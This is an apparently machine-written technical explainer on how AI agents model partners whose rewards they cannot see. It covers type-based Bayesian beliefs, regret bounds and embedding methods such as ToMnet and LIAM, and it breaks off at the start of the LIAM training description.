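# Modelling other agents' behaviour without access to their reward function

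## Whose reward is unknown, and when

An artificial agent often has to work alongside a person or another program whose aims it does not know. In *agent modelling*, the agent watches what the other party does, builds a prediction or summary from it, and uses that to choose its own actions. Machine learning usually expresses aims as a *reward function*, a rule that gives a number to each situation and action, and the standard ways of training an agent need those numbers. When the other party is a stranger, the agent has no access to these numbers, and sometimes they do not exist.

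Software assistants don't know the reward function of a new user. OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, can schedule meetings and make travel arrangements, according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*. OpenAI launched them in September 2026 for its Pro subscribers only. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told Ortiz (2026), in *Dots opens up*, that a limited start would help the company learn how people use them. In December, OpenAI opened them to subscribers who pay 20 dollars a month, as Bonifacic reported in *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users* (2026).

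Suppose a new user asks an agent for running shoes. *AcCoRD* (2026), a paper on testing such agents, uses this example and distinguishes the goal, a pair of running shoes, from preferences such as a price under 80 dollars and the colour white. The agent receives an opening instruction and can then search the shop or ask questions. A blue pair at 75 dollars would meet the goal but disappoint the user. The agent never sees how much it would disappoint them compared with a white pair at 95 dollars.

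### States, policies and returns

The standard terms are easier to learn from a small example. *Learning to Assist Agents by Observing Them* (Keurulainen, Westerlund and colleagues, 2021) uses a simulated seven-by-seven grid with an L-shaped wall and four possible destinations. A walker heads for one of the four. The *state* is the full description of the situation at a given moment, here the positions of the walker, the wall and the destinations. An *action* is a move available to the walker: up, down, left, right or stay. The walker's *policy* is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Its *reward function* gives a small penalty for every step and a positive reward for reaching the right destination.

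The *return* is what the rewards of a whole run add up to. Most work shrinks later rewards by a *discount factor* $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, so that

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 10 two steps away counts as 8.1 now. *Reinforcement learning* means adjusting a policy by trial and error to raise its average return.

Keurulainen's grid also has a second agent, which watches the walker on earlier runs and then decides once whether to accept a penalty to open a shortcut through the wall. The agent whose behaviour the designers control is called the *ego agent*, and the other is its *partner*. The second agent here is a *helper*, an ego agent whose task is to serve its partner's goals.

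With two agents the mathematical frame becomes a *Markov game*. In the version that Zintgraf, Devlin and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Interactive Bayesian Reinforcement Learning via Meta-Learning*, use, all agents act at the same moment, the next state depends on all their actions, and each agent receives a reward of its own. Write $a$ for the ego agent's action, $b$ for the partner's, and $P(s' \mid s, a, b)$ for the probability that state $s'$ follows state $s$. If the partner keeps to a fixed policy $\mu(b \mid s)$, the ego agent can average over what the partner might do,

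$$P_\mu(s' \mid s, a) = \sum_b \mu(b \mid s)\, P(s' \mid s, a, b),$$

and treat the partner as part of the environment. With a different partner the environment looks the same and behaves differently. Only the partner's behaviour gives the difference away.

### Three rewards

Researchers who describe their agents as working without reward can mean different rewards. One is the partner's reward function, which scores outcomes from the partner's point of view. Another is the *training reward*, which the ego agent receives while its developers are still adjusting it. A third is any reward the ego agent receives later, in *deployment* (papers often say "test time"), when it meets new partners. An agent that has one of these does not necessarily have another.

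In the grid example, the helper has no access to the walker's reward function or policy and sees only the first few steps of earlier walks. During training, however, it receives the walker's own reward, minus the penalty for opening the wall. With enough of these reward values, a helper can do without the function that produces them.

In *Agent Modelling under Partial Observability for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Papoudakis, Christianos and Albrecht (2020) give each agent a separate reward function and train the ego agent on its own reward. In one test, the ego agent gathers food beside a partner and is rewarded for its own contribution to the harvest. After training, its policy takes only its own observations and past actions as input, not rewards.

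Zintgraf and colleagues' ego agent bases each action on a history that includes the rewards it has received so far. They assume nothing about the partners' rewards, but they do assume, in a footnote, that the ego agent has a reward that leads to the desired behaviour if the agent pursues it selfishly. This is a strong assumption for a helper, since the desired behaviour is whatever suits the partner.

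An agent can also receive rewards as it acts without having had a training phase first. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies repeated assistance games, in which a human and a helper share one reward that depends on a preference only the human knows. Each round, the helper sees the human's action, responds, and receives the shared reward. The helper learns how well it did but not what the human wanted, so it cannot work out what a different response would have earned.

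In *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014), the helper has a list of goals a user might pursue and the reward function for each, but is not told which goal the user is currently pursuing. It can plan directly from the reward functions, so nobody has to give it rewards.

In *Learning to Collaborate with Unknown Agents in the Absence of Reward*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues study the most extreme case. Their agents get no reward from the partners' real task, even in training, and the partners may never have defined one. They contrast this with *ad hoc teamwork*, in which an agent cooperates with teammates it has neither trained with nor agreed conventions with, but which they say still assumes the agent knows the shared reward. Their own agents train on invented rewards. The designers sample many possible reward functions, train stand-in partners on them,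 and rely on the real partner falling somewhere in that range.

A person may not know their own reward function either. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers someone who is still learning by trial and error what is good for them, while an observer sees only what they do. Even if the person acted perfectly, the observer could not determine their exact reward function from behaviour alone.

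Assistants such as the shoe buyer can usually observe rewards from a limited number of users during development, but after deployment they observe the user's actions and no explicit reward. *Towards Deployment of Robust Cooperative AI Agents* (Ghosh, Tschiatschek and colleagues, 2020) describes this situation with a formal model in which a hidden parameter fixes the user's preferences and habits. A developer can pay test users to score every purchase, but asking a customer to do so would be expensive and would get in the way of the service.

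When customers return shoes, complain or cancel a subscription, they give some indication of their reward, but the agent still observes only behaviour. A return may mean the wrong colour or a tight fit, and turning it into a score requires a model of the customer, which the agent lacks. Methods should therefore be tested with access to reward during development and only to behaviour after deployment. A method that needs reward scores after deployment fails this test, however well it performs in the laboratory.

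### Predicting a partner, responding to it, serving it

An agent can predict another agent's next move accurately without using the prediction to choose its own. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, had large language models play 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against an opponent that always made the same move. A win scored 1 point and a loss scored −1. When asked to predict the opponent's move, the base version of the largest LLAMA-2 model was right 96.8% of the time. A player acting on those predictions would have scored 0.048 points a round less than perfect play. The model's actual moves scored 0.971 points a round less than perfect play, about the same as random moves.

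Riemer and colleagues call the ability to predict other agents' behaviour *literal theory of mind* and the ability to adapt to it *functional theory of mind*. "Theory of mind" is the psychologists' term for understanding what others think and want. They measure functional theory of mind by *regret*, the reward of the best possible response minus the reward the agent got. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, discusses the same problem under the term "knowing-doing gap".

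*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models, most of them much newer than the LLAMA-2 models and one of them GPT-5.4, as agents in a simulated household where each agent knows things the others do not. On the hard half of the tasks, the models correctly answered 45.0% of the questions about their partners' knowledge, but no model completed any task in all three of its attempts, so they could often report what a partner knew but could not reliably act on it.

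The contrast is smaller than it looks, though, because the generator of the hard tasks worked mostly from examples that leading models had already failed, and three successes out of three is a strict standard. On the other half of the benchmark, Gemini-Flash succeeded in 42.5% of its attempts but answered only 27.5% of the questions correctly, so a model can also act better than it answers.

Responding well is also different from helping, since regret counts only the ego agent's own points. Zintgraf and colleagues trained an agent on the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head for each other. If both swerve, each gets 1. If only one swerves, that driver gets 0 and the other gets 8. If neither does, each loses 1. Each partner would swerve once the ego agent had swerved a certain number of times in a row, which was one, two or three depending on the partner. Over 13 rounds, the best strategy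 is to keep swerving until the partner swerves too, which reveals that number, and from then on to swerve that many times before driving straight. The agent learned this strategy. It modelled its partner correctly and responded optimally, but the partner got 0 whenever it swerved alone.

Serving a partner means raising the partner's return under the partner's own reward function. Responding well amounts to the same thing only to the extent that the training reward matches the partner's, as it largely does in Keurulainen's grid.

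Serving another agent does not always require a prediction. Keurulainen and colleagues trained one helper that saw none of the walker's past behaviour. It averaged a return of −4.82, against −5.19 for always opening the wall and −5.85 for never opening it. When all four destinations lie beyond the wall, a shortcut helps any walker.

### Embeddings, beliefs and bits

Methods that do model the partner share an encoder-decoder design. The *encoder* is a neural network that turns a record of behaviour into a short list of numbers, the *behaviour embedding*. The *decoder* is a second network that reconstructs something about the partner, such as its next action, from the embedding alone. Training both networks to reduce the reconstruction error pushes the encoder to keep whatever matters for predicting the partner. Papoudakis and colleagues discard the decoder after training, because the ego agent's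 policy needs only the embedding.

A *posterior belief* is a set of probabilities over what the partner might be like, updated after observing its behaviour. If an assistant initially thinks a traveller is equally likely to love aisle seats, and book one 90% of the time, or to hardly care, and book one 30% of the time, then after one aisle booking the probability that the traveller loves them is $0.9/(0.9+0.3) = 0.75$. After a second it is 0.9. These updates follow Bayes' rule, which multiplies each earlier probability by how strongly that hypothesis predicted what happened, then rescales the results so that they total 1. Zintgraf and colleagues approximate such a belief with an encoder that outputs a mean and a spread instead of a single point, and the spread narrows with more observations of the partner.

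*Entropy* measures how uncertain a belief is, in bits:

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x) \log_2 p(x)$$

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin weighted 90–10 has about 0.47 bits, and a certain outcome has 0. Fern and colleagues proved that when help never hurts and the user always takes useful help, a simple helper that looks only one step ahead has an average loss, compared with a helper that knows the goal, of at most the entropy of the goal distribution.

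*Mutual information* is the number of bits by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another, $I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y)$. If a switch is up or down equally often and a lamp always matches it, the switch's position carries 1 bit of information about the lamp. If the lamp matches nine times in ten, the position carries about 0.53 bits, and if the switch isn't connected to the lamp, it carries none. Mutual information can also measure how much a person's actions reveal about their goal, or how much those actions affect what happens next.

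### Two doors

Fern and colleagues tested their helper in the "doorman domain". A user crosses a grid of 49 cells to fetch something such as wood, food or gold, and has to open a door to enter each new cell. After each of the user's actions, the helper can open one door. With twelve graduate students as users, the helper cut the number of actions they needed by 55% under one planning method and 51% under another. Opening doors at random would save 25%, and a helper that knew the goal would save 78%. Opening a wrong door is no worse than doing nothing in this domain, so the helper can guess without penalty.

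A smaller example, in which guessing has a price, makes it easier to compare methods. A partner wants to get into room A or room B, and at the outset both are equally likely. It moves one step at a time. Each step goes toward the room it wants with probability 0.8 and toward the other room with probability 0.2, independently of earlier steps. The helper watches and has a single action to take: it can open door A, open door B, or clear both doorways slowly. The outcomes are worth this much to the partner:

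| Helper's action | Partner wants room A | Partner wants room B |
|---|---|---|
| Open door A | 10 | 0 |
| Open door B | 0 | 10 |
| Clear both slowly | 7 | 7 |

The table gives the partner's reward function. If developers also reward the helper with these numbers during training, the table is the helper's training reward function too. In deployment, the helper sees only steps toward A or B, and it receives no reward after it acts.

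## Partner types and the cost of not adapting

The helper in the two-door example doesn't know which room its partner wants, but it can apply Bayes' rule because it knows that there are only two possibilities and how a partner would walk in each case. One step toward room A raises the probability of "wants A" from 0.5 to 0.8, so opening door A is worth 8 on average, against 7 for clearing both doorways. A second step toward A raises the probability to 0.94. If the second step goes toward B instead, the probability falls back to 0.5, so clearing both doorways is the better choice.

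"Wants A" and "wants B" are *partner types*. A type is a parameter that fixes what a partner prefers and how it behaves. In the type-based approach, designers list possible types. The agent keeps a belief over these types, updates it after each observed action, and plays a *best response*, the policy with the highest expected return given that belief.

### Keeping a list of possible partners

Types come from game theory, where Harsanyi introduced them in 1967 to analyse games whose players lack information about one another. Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy (2015), in *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours*, trace the idea into artificial intelligence. In 2005 Bowling and McCracken used a book of team plays to control a single robot soccer player. Stone and colleagues later posed ad hoc teamwork as a formal challenge. Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Ad Hoc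 Teamwork Research*, describe type-based methods as common in the work that followed.

The standard belief update applies Bayes' rule to everything the partner has done:

$$\Pr(\theta \mid H_t) \propto P(\theta) \prod_{\tau < t} \pi_\theta(b_\tau \mid H_\tau)$$

Here $\theta$ is a type, $P(\theta)$ its initial probability, $H_\tau$ the history up to time $\tau$, and $\pi_\theta(b_\tau \mid H_\tau)$ the probability that a partner of this type would take the observed action $b_\tau$. To choose its own action, the agent looks ahead through possible futures, including what it would learn in each, and weights them by its belief. If the two-door helper can watch two steps before acting, and opens a door when both steps point to it but otherwise clears both doors, it earns 8.64 on average, compared with 8 when it acts after one step. The computation required grows exponentially with the depth of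 the lookahead.

An agent can also act to learn about its partner. In decision theory, the expected benefit of getting a piece of information is called the *value of information*. The 2017 survey *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* describes several methods that add this value to the score of each action. Probing at random is riskier because the probe may change how the partner behaves.

When the partner keeps to one type, and that type is on the agent's list with a probability above zero, the agent's predictions eventually become correct. Albrecht and colleagues proved this by extending an older game-theoretic result. But correct predictions don't always identify the type. In one of their examples, two types cooperate for as long as the agent does. After the agent defects, one type becomes permanently hostile with probability 0.1 and the other with probability 0.5. Even if the agent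 defects and the partner becomes permanently hostile, the agent can't be sure which type the partner is.

Lists of partner types come from experts, from recorded behaviour, or from agents that developers train for the purpose. Mirsky and colleagues mention researchers who took their types from programs that a large class of students submitted for an assignment. Hand-made types are coarse, and *Controlling Type Confounding in Ad Hoc Teamwork with Instance-wise Teammate Feedback Rectification* (2023) argues that most work ignores differences between individuals of the same type. Albrecht and Stone (2019), in *Reasoning about Hypothetical Agent Behaviours and their Parameters*, partly address this by giving each type adjustable parameters, which the agent estimates while working out which type it faces.

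Developers of language-model agents still use lists of partner types. *Large Language Model Orchestration under Heterogeneous Preferences via Explicit Persona Inference* (2026) keeps a belief over a fixed library of personas. *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (2026) uses a list of skills, and its belief update allows for a teammate who switches between them. In *ReCollab*, Wallace, Siddique and Cao (2025) use a language model to classify partners in the cooking game Overcooked by type, based on short records of their behaviour.

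Agents need some way to adapt to different partners. In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) gave pairs of agents a maze in which each could see about half the cells. They tested 32 language models, and nearly all did worse with a copy of themselves than alone. In one exchange, a copy of grok-3 gave coordinates as row and column, while its partner, another copy, read them as column and row. A list of two partner types, one for each coordinate order, would cover that misunderstanding.

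### What a fixed policy costs

Ghosh and colleagues replace the list with a continuous space of types, $\Theta$. Seen from the ego agent's side, each type $\theta$ in the space produces a decision problem of its own:

$$\mathcal{M}(\theta) = (S, A, T_\theta, R_\theta, \gamma, D_0)$$

$S$ is the set of states, $A$ the set of the ego agent's actions, $\gamma$ the discount factor and $D_0$ the distribution of starting states. $T_\theta$ gives the next-state probabilities with a partner of type $\theta$, and $R_\theta$ is a reward between 0 and $r_{\max}$ that reflects what this partner wants. *Towards Deployment of Robust AI Agents for Human-Machine Partnerships* (Ghosh, Mahdavi and colleagues, 2019), an earlier version of the work, uses the example of a car whose owner prefers scenic routes to fast ones and needs more support when driving manually in confusing situations.

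The agent observes rewards only during training, when it works with a limited set of types, $\Theta^{\text{train}}$. Write $J_\theta(\pi)$ for the expected return of policy $\pi$ with a partner of type $\theta$, and $\pi^*_\theta$ for the best response to that type. The objective is

$$\min_\pi \max_{\theta \in \Theta} \left[ J_\theta(\pi^*_\theta) - J_\theta(\pi) \right].$$

The bracketed term is the agent's regret from not knowing the partner's type. Minimising the largest regret protects the partner for whom the agent falls furthest short of what was possible.

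In the two-door example, a helper that ignores its partner does best by always clearing both doorways, which gives a regret of 3 with either type. Acting after one step cuts this to 2, and the two-step rule to 1.36. A loss of 3 out of 10 is tolerable, but Ghosh and colleagues proved that in some problems the worst regret of a fixed policy has no upper limit.

It takes little to build such a problem. Remove the slow option, put $n$ doors in the corridor, and repeat the game every day with a partner who always wants the same door. Partner and helper move at the same moment, and every day starts from the same state. The right door pays $r_{\max}$ and any other pays nothing. A helper that knows the type collects $r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ in total. A fixed policy opens each door with some constant probability, and at least one door gets a probability of $1/n$ or less. With the partner who wants that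 door, the regret is at least

$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right)\frac{r_{\max}}{1-\gamma}.$$

For $r_{\max} = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the loss is 5 out of a possible 10 with two doors and 9.9 with a hundred. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the loss grows without limit. A helper that watches where the partner goes on the first day, and opens that door from then on, never loses more than one day's reward and needs no reward signal.

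A fixed policy here is one that depends only on the current state. If the state included the partner's last move, the rule "open the door it last went to" would count as fixed and would work very well. The result therefore shows that the policy needs information about the partner's behaviour, but doesn't establish how the policy must get it. A fixed policy also doesn't do badly in every problem. In Keurulainen's grid, for example, some walls are worth opening for any walker. The benefit of adapting depends on how well the best fixed policy does across partner types.

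### What a wrong guess costs

An agent that adapts will usually get the type slightly wrong. Suppose it plays the best response to an estimate $\hat\theta$ that lies within a distance $\epsilon$ of the true type $\theta$. The guarantee in Ghosh and colleagues' paper is

$$J_\theta(\pi^*_{\hat\theta}) \ge J_\theta(\pi^*_\theta) - \frac{\epsilon\,\alpha\, r_{\max}}{1-\gamma} - \frac{\mathcal{I}\sqrt{2\beta\epsilon}\; r_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

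| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| $\epsilon$ | Distance between the estimated and the true type | 0.05 |
| $\alpha$ | How fast rewards change with type, as a share of $r_{\max}$ | 1 |
| $\beta$ | How fast the partner's behaviour changes with type | 0.5 |
| $\mathcal{I}$ | The partner's influence: how far it can shift the next-state probabilities by changing its action | 0.2 |
| $r_{\max}$ | The largest reward in one step | 1 |
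| $\gamma$ | The discount factor | 0.9 |

The measure of behavioural change behind $\beta$ is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*. It is zero when two policies are identical and infinite when one of them rules out an action that the other takes.

With the example values, the reward term is $0.05/0.1 = 0.5$ and the behaviour term is $0.2 \times \sqrt{0.05}/0.01$, or about 4.5. So for a small error in the type, the guarantee allows a loss of about 5 out of a possible 10, as much as the helper with two doors loses by ignoring its partner. A bound this loose is little use as a forecast, but it shows what matters. If the partner has no influence on what happens next, the behaviour term is zero. Otherwise, because of the square root, cutting that term to a tenth takes an estimate a hundred times as accurate.

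Part of the looseness comes from the method of proof. Bounds of this family let the error in the next-state probabilities pile up at every step, until it exceeds the total probability there is to get wrong. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, removed this double counting and found the exact worst case for the error in a single policy's value,

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1-\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma(1-\epsilon_T/2)},$$

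where $\epsilon_R$ is the error in the rewards and $\epsilon_T$ the error in the next-state probabilities. Setting $\epsilon_R = \epsilon\alpha = 0.05$ and $\epsilon_T = \mathcal{I}\sqrt{2\beta\epsilon} \approx 0.045$ gives 2.1. Choosing a policy with a wrong model can cost twice that, 4.2, because the model may undervalue the best policy and overvalue the one the agent picks. That is better than 5, but not by much.

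The same doubling shows that the guarantee's reward term is too small by a factor of two. In one counterexample, the partner has no influence and the helper has two actions, worth 0.599 and 0.501 to the true type but 0.549 and 0.551 to the estimated type. No reward estimate is off by more than 0.05. The helper picks the second action and loses 0.098 at every step, or 0.98 in total, but the formula allows only 0.5. Doubling the term corrects the guarantee, and the earlier example then gives about 5.5.

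With a discount factor of 0.99 and everything else unchanged, the guarantee as printed limits the loss to about 450, and Lobel and Parr's version limits it to 141. The largest possible loss is 100, so neither limit rules anything out. Ghosh and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.99 in their experiment.

### AdaptPool and AdaptDQN

Ghosh and colleagues' two algorithms use the same loop in deployment. At each step the agent observes the state, estimates the partner's type from its past actions, acts on the estimate, and records what the partner did. Estimating and acting are separate, so the agent never chooses an action in order to learn about the partner. Ghosh and colleagues accept this because it makes the mathematics tractable.

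*AdaptPool* computes the best response to every training type in advance and stores each policy with its type. In deployment, it finds the stored type closest to the current estimate and follows that policy. If every possible partner lies within $\epsilon'$ of a stored type and the estimate lies within $\epsilon''$ of the true type, the guarantee holds with $\epsilon = \epsilon' + \epsilon''$. But the pool grows quickly with the number of preferences. Two preferences that each run from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.25 make 81 types, and ten make about 3.5 billion.

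*AdaptDQN* replaces the pool with one neural network, which takes the state and the type as input and outputs a *Q-value* for each action. The Q-value is the expected return from taking that action now and playing well afterwards. Training repeats the following steps.

1. Draw a type at random from the training set.
2. Compute the best response to it, along with the exact Q-values.
3. Adjust the network to shrink the squared difference between its output and those values.

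In deployment, the agent feeds its estimate into the network and takes the action with the highest Q-value. Unlike a pool, the network can interpolate between training types, but the guarantee doesn't apply to the network.

Both algorithms work with any method of estimating the partner's type. In the experiment, Ghosh and colleagues used a form of inverse reinforcement learning, which estimates a reward function from behaviour. Their method searches for the preferences that make the partner's moves most probable, assuming that the partner chooses better actions more often than worse ones. The estimate starts at zero for every preference and changes only at the end of each 500-step episode.

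### The gathering game

The test uses a five-by-five grid with two kinds of fruit, each in a fixed cell and in unlimited supply. A partner's type is a pair of numbers between −1 and 1, one for the value of each kind of fruit. The helper earns these values for the fruit it collects. It loses 5 when it enters the partner's cell and 2 when it stands next to the partner. Moves go as intended 80% of the time. The partner plans as if the helper were not there.

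Ghosh and colleagues ran 441 partner types, ten times each, for up to 1,000 episodes. They compared their two adaptive algorithms with three baselines: the best response to a random type, the fixed policy with the smallest worst-case regret, and the fixed policy with the best average. The last two kept the helper away from the partner and all the fruit, which is sensible if the partner dislikes fruit but useless if the partner wants it. The adaptive algorithms had a far smaller worst-case regret than all three baselines, and a pool with closely spaced types did better than a sparse one.

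This is good evidence that adapting helps when the model of the partner is right, as it was by design in this experiment. The simulated partners chose their moves by the same kind of rule that the estimator assumes. They also all came from the square of types that the training set covered. AdaptDQN trained on the grid of 81 types, and every test partner was within 0.15 of one of them. The agent could observe up to half a million moves, whereas the customer in the shoe-buying example will have bought the shoes long before the first update.

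Even so, the estimates for some partners stayed far from the truth, usually because different types behave almost identically. Ghosh and colleagues point out that in those cases the agent could still predict the partner's moves and still beat the baselines. But a helper also needs to know the type because the rewards depend on it. Suppose that one two-door partner is in a hurry, so that slow clearing is worth 2 to it instead of 7. It walks exactly like any other, so the helper can't detect the difference by watching. After one step each way, the helper will clear both doorways, even though a blind guess would have been worth 5.

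### Partners who are not on the list

The guarantee requires behaviour to change smoothly with type, and people who follow strict rules don't meet this requirement. For example, if two shoppers have strict price limits of 79 and 80 dollars, the second always buys shoes priced at 79.50 and the first never does. The divergence between them is therefore infinite, and no value of $\beta$ is large enough. Shoppers who gradually become less likely to buy as the price rises don't cause this problem.

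The problem is worse when the designers have left out something the partner cares about. A partner in the gathering game who likes to stay near the walls is still described by two numbers, one for each fruit. AdaptPool then follows the policy of the nearest stored type, since there is always a nearest one. The guarantee does not apply here, because the partner's true type is not a point in the space and so has no distance from the estimate.

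A belief over a list of types goes wrong in a similar way, often while the agent becomes more confident. Suppose the partner in the two-door example wants neither room and wanders at random. After 25 steps, there is a 69% chance that the helper is at least 98% sure of one room or the other. Bayes' rule compares the listed types only with each other, and as Albrecht and colleagues stress, the resulting belief does not measure whether any of them is true. In one of their examples, a partner alternates left, right, left, right, and the agent has to match it once to finish the task. The only type on the agent's list alternates right, left, right, left. The agent picks the wrong side every time, expects to succeed on the next move, and never finishes.

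An agent can detect such failures. Albrecht and colleagues have it simulate what a partner of the favoured type would have done and test whether the real actions look out of place. Someone who wants room A should take about 20 of 25 steps toward it, so only 14 would look out of place, even though 14 are enough to make the helper 98% sure. An agent that rejects every type on its list can fall back on a *maximin* policy, whose worst-case outcome is the best available. For the two-door helper, this means clearing both doorways.

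Partners who change type cause a different failure. The standard update multiplies probabilities, so a single action that a type rules out sets that type's probability to zero permanently, and a partner who switches can eliminate every type on the list. Adding the probabilities avoids this but misjudges steady partners. If a partner always plays A, the agent settles on a probability of two-thirds for "always plays A" and one-third for "plays A or B at random". Other methods let the belief drift back toward its starting point. Ghosh and colleagues' guarantee applies only to a partner who does not change, although they expect some robustness because the estimate keeps changing.

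Designers can also let the agent expand its list of types by fitting a new model to an unfamiliar partner's behaviour or adjusting an old one. Mirsky and colleagues describe such methods but still count unfamiliar teammates among the field's crucial open problems. In robot soccer, a better prediction of a teammate's next pass is most of what the agent needs, since the whole team wants to score. A helper is worse off because it needs to know what its partner wants, and a type learned from behaviour alone lacks the reward function $R_\theta$ that designers supplied for each of the original types.

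## Learning a compact summary of a partner from its actions

Designers can model partners without having to write a list of partner types. They can record many partners and train an encoder to produce a behaviour embedding that captures the differences useful for predicting them.

A good embedding for the two-door example is easy to construct by hand. Let $d$ be the number of steps toward room A minus the number toward room B. The probability that the partner wants room A is then $4^d/(1+4^d)$. Given $d$, the order and total number of steps don't affect this probability, so $d$ contains all the information in the record about the partner's goal. An encoder that learns to predict the partner's next steps should learn an equivalent embedding, even if its designers never specified that there are two rooms.

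The embedding $d$ is only a number and has no meaning without the networks that use it, whereas a type such as "wants A" comes with a policy and a reward function that designers wrote down. An embedding also contains much less information than a copy of the partner's policy, which would give a probability for every action in every state, including states the partner has never visited. A decoder can predict the partner's actions in those states, but only by relying on what similar partners did there. An embedding doesn't estimate the partner's reward either, since the two-door partner gets the same $d$ whether or not it is in a hurry.

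### Character and mental state

Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Theory of Mind*, built a network that several later methods draw on. Their *ToMnet* is a pure observer. It watches agents move through small grid mazes and predicts what they will do, but takes no actions itself. It sees the whole maze and every move, but has no access to the agents' reward functions, policies or names. The network consists of three parts:

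- The *character net* reads an agent's earlier episodes, turns each into a vector, and adds the vectors up. The sum is the character embedding.
- The *mental state net* reads the current episode so far, together with the character embedding, and outputs a mental state embedding.
- The *prediction net* takes both embeddings and the current state. It predicts the agent's next move, the objects it will pick up and the cells it will visit.

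Character is meant to cover what stays the same across episodes, such as a favourite object, while mental state covers what changes within an episode, such as what the agent has already seen. The network's weights are the same for all agents, so they store what the agents have in common.

A simple experiment shows how much this common knowledge matters. Each agent had fixed odds for its five possible moves and ignored the maze. In one population, most agents had a strong favourite move, and in another the odds were more even. By Bayes' rule, one step left should raise the predicted chance of another from 20% to about 96% in the first population, but only to 25% in the second. ToMnets closely approximated this inference for the population they had trained on, but predicted other populations less well.

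In a harder experiment, the agents were neural networks that had learned to fetch a favourite object. Some were blind, some could see nearby cells but had no memory, and some had both sight and memory. The table gives ToMnet's average loss on 120 agents not used in training. For next-move prediction, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability ToMnet gave to the agent's actual move, so lower is better. Assigning equal probability to each of the five moves would give a loss of 1.61.

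| Embeddings available to the prediction net | Loss, next move | Loss, objects picked up |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.12 | 0.36 |
| Mental state only | 0.98 | 0.30 |
| Character only | 0.86 | 0.16 |
| Both | 0.73 | 0.14 |
| Both, but with another agent's character | 1.69 | 0.78 |

The network typically gave the correct move a probability of 48% (a loss of 0.73), compared with 33% without embeddings. Character alone was almost enough to predict which object an agent would pick up, but the next move also depended on the agent's mental state. When the network used another agent's character embedding, its predictions were worse than random guessing. Mistaking one partner for another can therefore hurt predictions more than ignoring the differences between partners.

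The blind agents also had favourite objects, but they couldn't see them, so their behaviour didn't reveal their preferences. In a version of ToMnet that outputs a mean and a spread, the part of the embedding that encoded other agents' favourites stayed at its starting value for the blind agents.

ToMnet could also infer a lot about an agent from a single episode. Rabinowitz and colleagues heavily penalised movement for a fifth of the agents in one population, so these agents usually took whatever object was closest. If an agent walked past nearby objects to reach a distant orange one, ToMnet predicted that the agent would seek the orange object again from anywhere in a new maze. If the agent took the closest object, a green one, ToMnet predicted that it would take whatever was near next time.

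*Machine Theory of Mind* also adapted the Sally-Anne test, which psychologists use to check whether a child understands that other people can be wrong. An agent saw its favourite object, left to visit another location, and sometimes missed the objects swapping places. ToMnet's input included every swap, but it still predicted that an agent too far away to notice would head back to the old spot, even after training in mazes where no swaps occurred. However, it overestimated how much distant swaps would affect the agents.

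Rabinowitz and colleagues had to train ToMnet on the agents' self-reported beliefs before it could output beliefs directly, and they doubt that this approach will scale to real settings. They left two larger problems for later work: observers with a limited view and observers that have to act. *ToMCAT* (2025) adapts the network to teams, using one model to make predictions about several types of teammate from different observers' viewpoints.

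### Imitating an agent and telling it apart

Grover, Al-Shedivat and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Policy Representations in Multiagent Systems*, trained an encoder to represent agents as embeddings. They trained it on two tasks at once, neither of which requires a reward.

The first task is imitation. The encoder turns one episode of an agent's behaviour into an embedding, and a policy network uses that embedding to predict the same agent's actions in a different episode. The embedding has to capture features of the agent's behaviour that carry over between episodes, because memorising the first doesn't help predict the second.

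The second task is identification. It uses three embeddings: a reference $r$ from one episode of an agent, $p$ from another episode of the same agent, and $n$ from an episode of a different agent. The loss is

$$\ell = \left(1 + e^{\lVert r-n\rVert - \lVert r-p\rVert}\right)^{-2},$$

where $\lVert r-n\rVert$ is the distance between $r$ and $n$. If $r$ is at distance 1 from $p$ and 3 from $n$, the loss is about 0.01. With the distances reversed, it is 0.78. Reducing this loss pulls embeddings of the same agent together and pushes those of different agents apart. The full objective adds the two losses, with a weight on the second.

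Training on identification alone did not always separate agents best. Grover and colleagues divided the distance between embeddings of the same agent by the distance between embeddings of different agents, so a lower ratio means better separation. For simulated wrestling robots new to the encoder, the ratio was 0.27 with identification, 0.23 with imitation and 0.21 with both. In a cooperative game, identification did best, but all three ratios were above 0.8, so the embeddings hardly separated new agents.

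In the speaker-listener game, a speaker sees which of three landmarks is the target and sends a short message to a listener, which has to go there. Listeners interpret messages differently, and the speaker's policy receives an embedding of the listener. With listeners from training, the speaker averaged −11.66 without an embedding and −11.77 with the combined embedding. With new listeners, the averages fell to −18.99 and −17.20, so the embedding recovered about a quarter of what the speaker lost without it.

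In wrestling, an agent given its opponent's combined embedding won 67% of its matches against an agent trained without embeddings. It did worse when given a different opponent's embedding, so it was using the information.

Grover and colleagues' encoder processes each pair of observation and action separately and averages the results, which discards the order of events. It can represent a wrestler who charges whenever the opponent is close, but not one who charges after being pushed three times. The encoder also needs a record of what the other agent observed, which an ego agent often doesn't have.

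### LIAM: a partner seen only from the outside

Papoudakis and colleagues designed *LIAM* (Local Information Agent Modelling) for an ego agent that sees only its own surroundings. The developers have the partner's observations and actions during training, but the ego agent doesn't have them in deployment. For example, a shop could ask test users to share their screens, then use that data to train an assistant that works only from what customers type.

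Each round of training goes as follows.

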